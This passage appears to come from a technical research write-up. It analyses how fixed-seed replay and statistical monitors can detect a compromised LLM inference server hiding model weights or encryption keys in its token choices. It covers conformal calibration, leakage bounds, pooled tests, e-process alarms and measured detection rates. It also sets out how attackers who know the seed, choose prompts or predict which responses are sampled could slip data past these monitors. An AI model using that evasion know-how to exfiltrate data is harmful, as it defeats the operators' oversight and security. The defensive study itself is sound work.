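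Existing detectors have this limitation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state that their false-alarm guarantee is an average over the prompts used for calibration. They warn that it can fail if the mix of prompts changes or if someone selects prompts adaptively. The defender may then have to recalibrate, or calibrate separately for different groups. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how often several tokens would be acceptable when an adversary chooses the prompts.

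### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a general way to set a threshold without a noise model. The defender collects *n* honest responses and gives each one a suspicion score, which can be almost any number that tends to be higher for stranger responses. To limit the false-positive rate per response to α, the defender sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

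$$r = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 honest responses and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, and the detector flags any new response that scores higher.

If a new honest response comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties at the threshold can only lower this rate.

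The argument holds for noise of any shape, even if the fixed-seed likelihood is inaccurate. A poor score makes the detector worse at finding payloads, but it doesn't raise the average false-positive rate above 1%.

The method needs at least 99 honest responses for a false-positive rate of 1%, and at least 9,999 for a rate of one in 10,000. With fewer, even the highest honest score is too low to serve as the threshold, and the detector can't flag anything. The true rate also depends on which honest responses happen to be in the calibration set. For a 1% target, it averages 1% over all possible sets of 999 responses, but for one particular set it would typically be between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

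The key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the honest responses carries no information, so the new one could have been any of them. Tokens from the same response break this assumption because honest mismatches cluster, but scoring whole responses avoids that problem. A change of GPU, a new mix of customers, or an accomplice who chooses their own prompts also breaks it.

### Why an exact guarantee for every prompt is impossible

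Without assumptions about the underlying distribution, a conformal method cannot offer an exact guarantee for each prompt. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain this limit on conditional guarantees in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, and they study weaker guarantees that lie between the marginal and the conditional kind.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) gives a more precise version of the earlier impossibility result. If the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value recurs, any method that is valid for each input under every possible distribution must give a trivial answer. For a detector, this means accepting practically every response, except the small share it may flag at random.

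Honest data from other prompts can't rule out unusual behaviour on a given prompt. Honest responses might get low scores on every prompt, or they might get low scores on all but one rare prompt, where they often score very high. The defender's calibration data almost certainly don't include that prompt, so the data look the same in both cases and lead to the same threshold. If the guarantee has to hold in both cases, the detector must accept high scores on that prompt. The same reasoning applies to every other rare prompt, so the detector ends up accepting high scores everywhere.

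Text prompts are discrete, and short ones such as "hello" recur constantly, so a defender could calibrate for each of those individually. But most long conversations occur only once, and the argument applies to them almost unchanged.

A defender can avoid this result by assuming, for example, that prompts with similar entropy have similar noise. The noise models use a stronger assumption, that the kind of noise is the same everywhere. The resulting guarantee holds only if the assumption is true.

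The defender could also accept a weaker guarantee and require a false-positive rate of at most 1% only in groups that make up at least 5% of traffic, without naming those groups in advance. An overall rate of 0.05% meets this requirement even if all the false alarms fall in a single group of the minimum size, because 0.05% of all traffic is 1% of a group that contains 5% of it. But achieving such a low rate requires a much higher threshold, which lets an attacker hide more data undetected in every group.

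### Calibrating in groups

Choosing the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately takes fewer resources. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), a paper on factual errors in model output, includes a short proof that this gives a guarantee for each group. Within a group, the new honest score is still equally likely to have any rank, so the usual argument applies.

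The groups could be based on serving stack, prompt length or response entropy, but each group needs its own honest data. Three serving stacks, four length bands and five entropy bands make 60 groups. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would require about 600,000 honest responses, or 10,000 per group.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr apply conformal methods to replay in *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, due to appear at the IEEE's WIFS workshop in December 2026. They say the method equalises the per-token false-positive rate across entropy strata (groups with similar entropy). It also tests each response as a whole, but that test controls the error rate only for a single check, so it doesn't cover a defender who keeps checking new responses indefinitely.

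Grouping positions by entropy makes sense because near-ties are more common when several tokens are plausible. With a single threshold, most false alarms would come from high-entropy positions. Equalising the false-alarm rates across groups requires a stricter threshold where the model is nearly certain and a more lenient one where it isn't. This treats honest customers more evenly but doesn't protect equally against theft, because the detector may accept more alternative tokens at the positions where the model has the most plausible ones.

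Within each group, the guarantee is still an average, and it can become outdated if the mix of prompts changes. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on identifying AI-generated text, notes that weighting can correct a conformal threshold for a known shift in the inputs. For example, if open-ended prompts rise from 5% to 10% of traffic, the defender gives each open-ended response in the calibration data a weight of 2 and each routine one a weight of about 0.95. The defender must therefore know or reliably estimate how much more common each kind of prompt has become. Weighting can't help if an accomplice's prompts are of a kind missing from the calibration data.

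The impossibility result applies to a defender with a fixed collection of past examples, but an AI company can generate new ones for any prompt in its log. It could generate 99 honest responses to the same prompt on trusted machines with new seeds, replay them all, and flag the customer's response if it scores higher than all of them. If the server is honest, the chance of a false alarm for that prompt is then at most 1%, averaged over seeds. The trusted machines would have to reproduce the noise of the live service, including its changing batches.

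For responses of 500 tokens, this means generating about 50,000 tokens per check. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generation at a few dollars per million tokens, so at three dollars each check would cost about 15 cents, plus the cost of the replays. Checking one response in a thousand on a service with 500 million responses a day would cost about $75,000 a day. Reserving the method for customers whose responses have already raised an alarm would be much cheaper. The defender should then test those customers' later responses, because the response that raised the alarm was singled out for its high score. Even if it were honest, it would not be equally likely to take any rank among the 100.

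## How much hidden data the honest baseline still allows

A detector's threshold determines both how often it flags honest tokens and how many different tokens an attacker can send without being flagged. A defender can count those tokens to calculate an upper limit on how much hidden data a response can carry, whatever method the attacker uses.

### Counting the tokens that pass

At each position, the verifier can estimate the fixed-seed likelihood of every token in the vocabulary as well as the one that the server sent. The tokens that reach the threshold τ form the admissible set:

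$$A_t(\tau) = \{\, i : \text{fixed-seed likelihood of token } i \text{ at position } t \ge \tau \,\}$$

In the earlier train example, the totals after the seed's random draws were 2.5 for "full", 2.1 for "late" and 0.4 for "early". A detector that accepts totals within 0.5 of the highest would pass "full" and "late", so the position could carry at most one hidden bit. A detector that accepts totals within 3 of the highest would pass all three words, which raises the limit to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If only "full" passed, the position could carry no hidden data, because $\log_2 1 = 0$.

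Rinberg and colleagues add up these limits over the whole response. For example, if a 500-token response has two admissible tokens at 40 positions and one at every other position, it can carry at most 40 bits of hidden data, an average of 0.08 bits per token.

The limit holds even if the noise model is wrong. A bad model may flag honest tokens or accept too many others, but the defender still knows exactly which tokens pass. The limit also assumes an attacker who knows the seed and fully uses every admissible token, so real attackers will probably achieve less. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the seed, it reached 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token, depending on the model and how much risk the attacker took.

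### The three-tier rule

Rinberg and colleagues combine the likelihood score with each token's rank by raw logit, which is its place in the model's order of preference before the temperature, the filters and the random draws have any effect. The two checks together sort tokens into three classes, where *R* is the rank cutoff:

| Class | Fixed-seed likelihood | Rank by raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | τ or higher | any |
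| Suspicious | below τ | within the top *R* |
| Dangerous | below τ | outside the top *R* |

With a cutoff of 8, the rule classes an honest token with an inexplicably bad likelihood score as suspicious rather than dangerous if it is among the model's eight top-ranked tokens. The main results count only honest tokens classed as dangerous as false positives, so the rule produces fewer false positives than the likelihood score would alone.

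The researchers measured the trade-off between false positives and leakage using 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They generated an honest response of up to 500 tokens to each prompt with each of four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For many combinations of τ and *R*, they calculated what share of these tokens the rule would class as dangerous and how much data an attacker could have sent in their place.

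A looser threshold flags fewer honest tokens and leaves more room for hidden data. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding a rank cutoff consistently gave a better trade-off than the likelihood score alone. In the researchers' main result, also for this model, leakage was less than 0.5% of the maximum, which would slow an attacker down by a factor of at least 200.

### One false alarm in a hundred tokens, or in ten thousand?

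The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The rate per token is below 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract, but 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%, in the list of contributions. The second figure is almost certainly right, because the plots show false-positive rates in per cent, so 10⁻² there means 0.01%.

At 1% per token, an honest response of 500 tokens would contain five dangerous tokens on average. At 0.01%, at most about one such response in 20 would contain any. Even at this lower rate, a company that checked one in a thousand of 500 million daily responses could get false alarms on up to 25,000 honest responses a day. The lower rate also fits the finding by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues that the rule raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream of 250 responses.

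The 0.01% figure is a rough estimate, since it corresponds to about 25 tokens in a sample of at most 250,000. The researchers' summary plot also shows the lowest leakage that any of the rank cutoffs achieved at each false-positive rate. A defender has to choose the cutoff in advance, so they would probably do slightly worse on new traffic.

### What the 0.5% is measured against

Rinberg and colleagues' baseline is an attacker who can send any token in the vocabulary, and so, by their estimate, about 16 bits per token. On that scale, 0.5% is 0.08 bits per token, the same rate as in the example with 40 two-token positions.

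Even a simple perplexity filter would catch an attacker who used all 16 bits. A more informative baseline is a filter that already forces the attacker to imitate the model's normal output, which would limit the hidden data to the model's sampling entropy. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wrong-seed test by Karvonen and colleagues implies that this entropy is at least 0.23 bits per token. Checking the seed lowers the limit about threefold, to 0.08 bits per token.

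The threefold gain is a cautious estimate, because 0.23 bits is the lowest entropy consistent with the test. If the true entropy were 0.8 bits, the gain would be tenfold. Real filters also enforce the normal distribution only loosely, so an attacker could get more data past them than the entropy limit allows. Still, most of the 200-fold slowdown comes from ruling out gibberish, which doesn't require a seed.

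### Suspicious tokens

The result also depends on what the defender does about suspicious tokens. Rinberg and colleagues note that a suspicious token can carry at most $\log_2 R$ bits, which is 2 bits with a cutoff of *R* = 4 and 3 bits with a cutoff of 8. But if the defender ignores suspicious tokens, the model's top *R* tokens all pass at every position. A cutoff of 4 would then allow at least 2 bits per token, or 12.5% leakage, and even a cutoff of 2 would allow 1 bit, or about 6%. Keeping leakage below 0.5% with any cutoff above 1 therefore requires the defender to restrict suspicious tokens as well.

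This weakness showed up in the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. Their alarm reacted only to dangerous tokens, so it never detected an attacker who didn't know the seed and sent 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. That attacker caused many mismatches, but they were all suspicious rather than dangerous.

A limit on suspicious tokens has to be strict. Suppose the defender tolerates five in a response of 500 tokens, with about seven possible alternatives for each. The number of different responses that meet this limit is

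$$\binom{500}{5} \times 7^5 \approx 2^{52}$$

so the allowance leaves room for up to 52 bits, or 0.10 bits per token. That is more than the 0.08 bits in the main result. Yet honest responses often contain several mismatches, so a much lower limit on each response would cause false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

### Prompts chosen by the accomplice

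The leakage figure is an average over honest responses to ordinary prompts, and the accomplice's prompts may leave more tokens admissible.

The train example suggests how to make a rough estimate. With Gumbel-max sampling at temperature 1, the average number of extra tokens that come within a small gap $G$ of the winning total is approximately

$$G \times \Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the next-token probability of token $i$. The sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. It was about 85% for Qwen3-30B-A3B in the wrong-seed test, so ordinary text has about 0.15 $G$ extra tokens per position. For text in which every position had a large number of equally likely tokens, the figure would be close to $G$, nearly seven times as high.

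If the detector accepted the same gaps as before, this would raise the limit from 0.08 to about 0.5 bits per token. This case is extreme, and the estimate assumes that unusual prompts don't also change the numerical noise. But it shows that an average over ordinary conversations can be several times too low for the traffic that matters most.

The defender can also look at individual customers instead of relying on the average. The verifier can work out the admissible sets for any response it replays, so a company could add up the limits on hidden data for each customer and investigate or slow down those with unusually high totals. Rinberg and colleagues similarly suggest limiting the traffic of users or GPUs in proportion to the suspicious tokens they produce.

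### A limit for attackers who know the seed

Rinberg and colleagues also prove three theorems about how fast an attacker can send data undetected. Theorem 5.1 is the most general and allows both the compromised server and the accomplice to know the seed. The detector computes the surprisal of the whole response under the fixed-seed distribution and flags the response if the average exceeds *r* bits per token.

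The proof is a counting argument. If a response of $\ell$ tokens passes, its probability must be at least $2^{-r\ell}$. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most $2^{r\ell}$ such responses can pass. An attacker must choose among them, so the attacker can send at most $r\ell$ bits, or $r$ bits per token.

This limit holds against any attacker, but it is loose. At the earlier log-likelihood threshold of −5, up to 148 tokens could in theory pass at one position, so the theorem allows up to 7.2 bits for a single token. The fixed-seed distribution usually leaves only one or two plausible tokens, so the true limit is far lower, but the defender has to measure the admissible sets to confirm this.

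The theorem's bound on the false-positive rate is even less useful. At thresholds low enough to restrict an attacker, the bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the rate at all. The only evidence for the rate therefore comes from measurement.

### Limits for an accomplice without the seed

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed and that the server cannot compute the random draws freely in advance. They use *p*, the probability, averaged over seeds, that a position has more than one permitted token, and *q*, the number of permitted tokens at such a position.

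Under Theorem 5.3, a secret key and a cryptographic hash function produce the random draws, and each draw depends on the tokens already chosen. The server can look up only a limited number of draws, in proportion to the length of the response. A company could enforce this by requiring the server to return tokens at a minimum speed, which leaves little time to search for favourable responses. The attacker can then send at most

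$$(p + \varepsilon)\log_2 q$$

bits per token with high probability, where ε is a small safety margin. For *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, this is 0.02 bits plus the margin.

The margin isn't small for a response of ordinary length. According to the proof, the chance that the server finds a response with a higher share $p'$ of positions that offer a choice is at most

$$N e^{-k D(p' \| p)}$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens, $N$ is the number of draws the server looks up, and $D$ is the relative entropy between the two rates, in natural units. With $k$ and $N$ both equal to 500 and *p* = 0.02, the expression is about 9.5 for a share of 4%, which rules nothing out. It falls below 0.001 only at a share of about 6%. The theorem therefore guarantees roughly 0.06 bits per token for a single response of 500 tokens, and approaches 0.02 only for much longer ones.

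A value of 0.02 for *p* is also optimistic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured honest mismatch rates that were all below 2%, but *p* has to be higher than the mismatch rate. This is because a detector that accepts honest mismatches must permit a second token at every near-tie, while honest servers send the prescribed token at most near-ties. The main result of up to 0.08 bits per token corresponds to a *p* of up to 0.08 if each near-tie has two permitted tokens.

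### The error in Theorem 5.2

Theorem 5.2 adds a stricter condition: the server must commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next one. It cannot look ahead at all, so the limit should be lower than in Theorem 5.3, and Rinberg and colleagues do describe the bound as very strong. The formula they print is

$$\log_2 q - h(1-p) - (1-p)\log_2(q-1)$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. For *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, this gives 0.86 bits per token, 43 times the 0.02 bits from Theorem 5.3. At *p* = 0, where the attacker never has a choice, the formula gives a full bit per token, although the correct answer is zero. The third and latest version of the paper still contains this formula.

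The mistake seems to come from a standard result about noisy channels, which applies when a symbol arrives wrong with a known probability. The theorem uses 1 − *p* as this error probability, but 1 − *p* is the share of positions where the seed dictates the token. With two possible tokens, the dictated one will be the one the attacker wanted about half the time, so if 1 − *p* is 98%, the symbol is wrong only about 49% of the time. The accomplice could learn a lot from a symbol that is wrong 98% of the time by assuming the opposite, but can learn almost nothing from one that is wrong 49% of the time.

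The proof describes the dictated token as uniformly random, so the error probability should be (1 − *p*)/2, or 49%. With that correction, the limit is about 0.0003 bits per token, far below the limit in Theorem 5.3, as expected under the stricter condition.

A defender shouldn't rely on 0.0003 either, because that figure is calculated by assuming that every position has the same 2% chance of offering a choice. If a tenth of positions have a 20% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but the same calculation gives 0.003 bits, ten times as much. Until someone publishes a corrected proof, Theorem 5.3 is safer to use. It also covers this case, because a server that cannot look ahead satisfies the theorem's limit on lookups.

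### What the defender has to trust

All of these limits fail if the attacker can influence the seed. A compromised server that could choose among 1,024 seeds for each response could send 10 bits through that choice, and every token would still match the replay. In a response of 500 tokens, this adds 0.02 bits per token to whatever the admissible sets allow. Restarting a response until a suitable seed comes up has the same effect, so the company also has to limit and record retries.

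Rinberg and colleagues contradict themselves about who may choose seeds. In their threat model, outside attackers can set the seed and the sampling parameters, but under their trust assumptions, no attacker can influence either. The second version is safer because an accomplice who chose seeds could look for ones that leave more tokens admissible than usual, though they couldn't put the payload into the seed because they don't yet have it. The researchers recommend that a trusted system generate long seeds and tie each one to its request, and advise companies not to let users set seeds.

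The log must record what left the data centre. If a compromised server could write the log, it could record the honest response and send a different one. The researchers suggest protecting the records with a Merkle tree, a hash structure in which a change to any entry also changes the value at the top. Other systems can keep copies of these top values, so an attacker would have to break into all of them to change past entries.

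The attacker must also be unable to predict which responses the verifier will check. If 1% of responses carry a payload, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. An attacker that knows the sample in advance can leave those 460 responses untouched. The verifier also needs protection because it holds a copy of the weights. A company could block all output from the verifier except its verdicts.

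Random checks can miss an attacker who puts all the data into one response. If the company checks one response in a thousand, the attacker goes unnoticed 99.9% of the time. This is a serious problem if the secret is small. The method doesn't help someone steal a large model, because a response of 500 tokens at 16 bits each holds only one kilobyte, and a terabyte would take a billion such responses.

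### From bits to days

The table below shows how long it would take to send out two models and a 256-bit encryption key. The service produces a terabyte of text a day, or 250 billion tokens at four bytes each, and the accomplice receives all of it.

| Limit | Bits per token | 60 GB model | 1 TB model | 256-bit key, in 500-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token in the vocabulary | 16 | 3 hours | 2 days | 1 |
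| Rough estimate for chosen prompts | 0.5 | 4 days | 64 days | 2 |
| Normal text, lowest estimate | 0.23 | 8 days | 139 days | 3 |
| Main result (under 0.5%) | 0.08 | 24 days | 400 days | 7 |
| Theorem 5.3 with *p* = 0.02, *q* = 2, no margin | 0.02 | 96 days | 4.4 years | 26 |

Rinberg and colleagues put the time to exfiltrate the 1 TB model at one day without the detector and more than 200 days with it. These figures are half those in the table because Rinberg and colleagues assume that a terabyte of text can carry a terabyte of payload. A four-byte token takes up 32 bits but can carry at most about 16 bits of payload. The ratio between the two times is 200 either way.

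The accomplice is unlikely to receive all of a company's traffic. With 1% of it, the accomplice would need about 110 years to steal the 1 TB model at 0.08 bits per token. The 100 trillion tokens required would cost $300 million at $3 per million. Limits on individual accounts and identity checks for large customers therefore add a great deal of protection by making it harder to collect a large share of the traffic.

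None of this protects a short secret. At 0.08 bits per token, an attacker can send an encryption key in seven responses, even if the company checks every response. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect, after 250 responses, an attacker who sent 0.03 bits per token through Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, sending a key would take 17 responses.

An attacker can also get around the limits on bulk theft by stealing a key. Rinberg and colleagues describe one who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less secure system and then needs only the key to open it. Slowing the inference server's output would not prevent this, so the company has to keep such keys in protected hardware that the server cannot read.

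## Combining weak evidence across many responses

A defender who raises an alarm at the first bad token will soon be investigating honest servers. Suppose the false-positive rate per token is 0.01%, the likely figure behind the main result of Rinberg and colleagues. If the false positives fall independently, the share of honest 500-token responses that contain at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 4.9\%$$

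The chance of at least one false alarm reaches 50% after 14 responses and 95% after 60. A stricter threshold only delays the problem. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1% over a million responses, the false alarm rate per token would have to be about one in 50 billion, and no defender has enough honest data to measure a rate that low.

A single response also contains too little evidence to reveal a slow leak. Honest responses from Qwen3-32B average about two and a half mismatches, so one or two extra could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation if a thousand responses average the same small excess.

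In a 2006 workshop paper, *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker argued that investigators who test every digital photograph on a seized computer for hidden messages will get many positive results even if the owner has hidden nothing. He proposed combining the results into one verdict on the whole collection, and called this method pooled steganalysis (steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages).

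### Customers, machines and time

The defender first has to decide which of a language model's responses belong in the same collection. Rinberg and colleagues say that no choice is right in every case, because the defender doesn't know whether a leak is concentrated in one customer's responses, in one machine's output, or in neither.

The example below shows how much the choice matters. Honest responses average two mismatches, with a standard deviation of three, and hidden data adds an average of half a mismatch per response. One compromised machine sends 1,000 responses containing hidden data, ten to each of 100 customers.

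| Pool | Responses in pool | With hidden data | Extra mismatches | Standard deviation of honest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| One customer | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| One machine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 95 |
| Whole service | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 3,000 |

The leak is obvious in the machine's total, where the excess is more than five standard deviations. The customer pools are too small to show it, and the pool for the whole service contains too many honest responses for it to stand out. If the leak had gone to one customer through many machines, that customer's pool would have been the best place to look.

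The length of the time window matters for the same reason. A window of an hour may hold too few responses, while one of a year may consist mostly of responses from before the break-in. A defender can test several pools and windows at once, but the false-alarm rates add up, so four tests that share a 1% limit can have only 0.25% each.

The defender also needs a rule for combining the scores. Ker compared three: counting the positive scores, averaging all the scores, and a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better a mixture of honest and altered items explains the scores than honest items alone. Averaging works well if extreme scores are rare, but honest score gaps have long tails, so their average stabilizes more slowly as the pool grows. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) still listed good pooling strategies among the things researchers lacked.

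### How many responses to check

The earlier sample of 460 responses comes from a short calculation. If a share $p$ of responses carry hidden data, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1% and a 99% chance, this gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99} \approx 459$$

which Rinberg and colleagues round to 460. They also consider a verifier that needs 100 affected responses before it can recognise a leak. The second and third rows extend their calculation to rarer leaks:

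| Share of responses with hidden data | Sample to include at least 1 | Sample to include at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 12,460 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 125,000 |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 1.25 million |

The size of the service hardly affects these numbers. Even the largest sample in the table is only 0.25% of 500 million daily responses. Rinberg and colleagues expect random checks to also deter attackers if accounts belong to verified customers and the penalty for being caught is high.

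But an affected response can be in the sample and still go undetected. A sample of 460 from the whole service would contain about five affected responses. In the example above, those five would add two or three mismatches to a total that varies by about 64 on honest servers. A sample of 460 is therefore enough only if a single affected response can be recognized on its own, as one full of gibberish could.

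To detect a subtler leak, the defender can sample each machine separately. In a sample of 460 responses per machine, the compromised machine would produce 230 more mismatches than expected, or about three and a half standard deviations. On a service with 10,000 machines, the defender would check 4.6 million responses, slightly less than 1% of a day's traffic.

### The square-root law

Larger pools also make it harder to hide data at a constant rate. The number of mismatches from honest servers grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but its random variation grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. Suppose 1% of honest tokens mismatch, independently of one another. A million tokens then produce about 10,000 mismatches, give or take 100, and a hundred million produce about a million, give or take 1,000. With a hundred times as much traffic, chance can explain only ten times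 as many extra mismatches.

This is the idea behind the square-root law of steganographic capacity, which Ker summarises as follows: the amount of information that someone can hide securely is eventually proportional to the square root of the space available. In the simplest version, $n$ independent positions each show some feature, such as a mismatch, with probability $p$. A payload of size $m$ affects about $m$ of the positions, and those show the feature with a different probability, $q$. The payload then shifts the total by

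$$m\,|q-p|$$

while chance moves it by about $\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, the shift eventually dwarfs the chance variation, and the defender can make a detector as accurate as they like by counting.

If $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, every detector does little better than guessing when $n$ is large. The proof uses relative entropy, which adds up over independent positions. When a payload affects a small share $m/n$ of positions, each of the $n$ positions contributes an amount proportional to $(m/n)^2$, so the total is proportional to $m^2/n$. This total shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the earlier limit on detectors applies.

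*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested four detection methods on a range of payload and cover sizes (the cover is the innocent material), and the results agreed closely with the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for sources in which each element depends on the one before. Both proofs assume that the changes are independent of one another. The law also requires the sender and recipient to share a secret key that grows at least in proportion to the payload.

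Such a law would make stealing a model's weights much harder. The weights are a payload of fixed size, and the number of responses needed to hide them would grow with the square of that size. A model ten times as large would need a hundred times as many responses.

### Why the law may not protect model weights

The square-root law holds only if the payload changes statistics the detector can measure. If $q$ equals $p$, there is no shift to accumulate, and the amount of hidden data can grow in proportion to the traffic. Filler, Ker and Fridrich considered an exact match unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because nobody knows the honest distribution perfectly.

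A compromised inference server has the model, so it knows the ordinary next-token distribution almost exactly. A defender without the seed therefore can't rely on the law to limit the hidden data. Using the seed makes the defender's position stronger, because the attacker would then have to match the fixed-seed distribution, which depends on rounding noise that is hard for either side to measure. If an attacker did match it, the hidden data could again grow steadily, at a rate limited by the entropy of that much narrower distribution.

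*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the law as universal. Some models of steganography allow slightly more than the square root, and others allow steady growth. According to the paper, the disagreement is mainly over which kinds of steganography are realistic.

The law can also fail if the baseline is poor, even without a perfect match, because the proof assumes that the detector knows $p$. If the defender knows only that the honest mismatch rate is between 1.0% and 1.1%, they have to tolerate 1.1%. When the true rate is 1.0%, an extra 1,000 mismatches per million tokens can go undetected, however long the monitoring lasts. Collecting more honest calibration data will close this gap.

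### A test that can run indefinitely

An inference server produces evidence one response at a time, and the defender wants to know about a leak as soon as possible. An ordinary statistical test with a 1% chance of a false alarm when run once is much more likely to produce at least one false alarm if it is repeated after each of thousands of responses. Ker recognised in 2006 that continuously arriving evidence would need a different theory, and left it for future work.

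Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a defender can check after every response without inflating the false-alarm rate. It works like repeated betting. The defender starts with one unit of money and bets that the next response will show signs of tampering. If the server is honest, the bets are fair or slightly unfavourable, so the defender's balance is unlikely ever to grow large. A large balance is therefore evidence of tampering.

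### Which mismatches count

A token mismatch anywhere in the response is nearly useless as a sign to bet on, because 41% to 87% of honest responses contain one, depending on the model. The monitor also has to consider the seeded margin. Up to about 40% of honest tokens mismatch at the narrowest margins but fewer than 0.1% at the widest, so a mismatch at a wide margin is much stronger evidence.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues sorted tokens into seven groups by margin and set the boundaries using 125 honest responses from each model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the boundaries were 0.04, 0.12, 0.24, 0.47, 1.05 and 2.29. Together with zero, these make seven thresholds. Each threshold defines the event that a response contains at least one mismatch with a margin at or above it. A response with two mismatches, at margins of 0.02 and 0.30, triggers the events for 0, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.24, but not the other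 three.

The method records only whether each event happens in a response, not how many mismatches there are. This discards some information but avoids assuming that tokens within a response are independent, which they aren't.

### How often an honest server could trigger an event

To estimate how often each event happens on an honest server, the researchers counted the events in another 125 honest responses. An event's share of these responses could be lower than its true rate by chance, so they used a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. They allowed a total error probability of 0.5% across the seven bounds, or about 0.07% each.

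Consider an event that never occurred in the 125 responses. If its true rate is $q$, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-q)^{125}$. The bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 0.07%:

$$(1-q)^{125} = \frac{0.005}{7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 5.6\%$$

The monitor must therefore tolerate the event in 5.6% of responses, even though no honest response has triggered it. If the event had occurred once, the bound would be 7.4%. If it had not occurred in 1,250 honest responses, the bound would be 0.6%. A loose bound can't cause false alarms, but it leaves more room for hidden data.

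### Multiplying the evidence

The monitor keeps a separate balance for each of the seven events and multiplies it after every response by

$$1 + \lambda\,(A - q^+)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, $q^+$ is the upper bound, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The monitor chooses $\lambda$ from earlier responses only. It bets nothing unless the event has been happening more often than the bound allows, and it never bets so much that one response could cut the balance by more than half.

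With a bound of 5.6%, the largest permitted bet multiplies the balance by about 9.4 if the event happens and by 0.5 if it doesn't. On an honest server that triggers the event in exactly 5.6% of responses, the average multiplier is

$$0.056 \times 9.4 + 0.944 \times 0.5 \approx 1$$

so the monitor gains nothing on average. If the honest rate is lower, it loses money.

The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven balances reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a balance that starts at 1, never goes negative and never grows on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200. Otherwise, a gambler could start with one unit, stop on reaching 200, and come out ahead on average in a game that gives no advantage. The limit holds no matter how long the monitor runs or how often the defender checks it. Including the 0.5% chance that a calibration bound was too low, the total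 chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

A company that ran a separate monitor on each of 10,000 machines would therefore expect at most 100 false alarms over the monitors' lifetime, as long as the calibration stayed valid. Raising an alarm at every dangerous token could instead flag up to 25,000 honest responses a day, even if the company checked only one in a thousand of its 500 million daily responses.

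The time to an alarm depends on how far the tampering pushes an event above its bound. Suppose one event has a bound of 5.6% and the other six contribute nothing, so its balance has to reach 1,400 for the average to reach 200. With the best fixed bet, the typical times are roughly as follows:

| Share of a compromised server's responses that trigger the event | Responses before the alarm |
|---|---|
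| 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 490 |
| 5% | practically never |

With 1,250 calibration responses and no sightings, the bound would be 0.6%, and the wait at 10% would fall from 490 responses to about 37.

### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against an attacker who didn't know the seed and an attacker who did. They recorded responses to 250 prompts for each setting, and from these they drew 1,000 random streams of 250 responses.

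The monitor caught the attacker that lacked the seed in every stream. This attacker can't tell which token the seed leads to or by what margin, so some of its mismatches have wide margins, which are rare among honest mismatches.

| Model | Bits per token | Median responses before the alarm | Bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 130 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 740 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 500 |
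| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 470 |

The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the rate by the number of responses and the average length of an honest response. These amounts are negligible for someone stealing model weights, but on three of the four models, an attacker could have sent a 256-bit encryption key before the alarm.

The attacker who knew the seed was much harder to detect. The next table shows the share of streams in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses:

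| Model | Lowest rate tested | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
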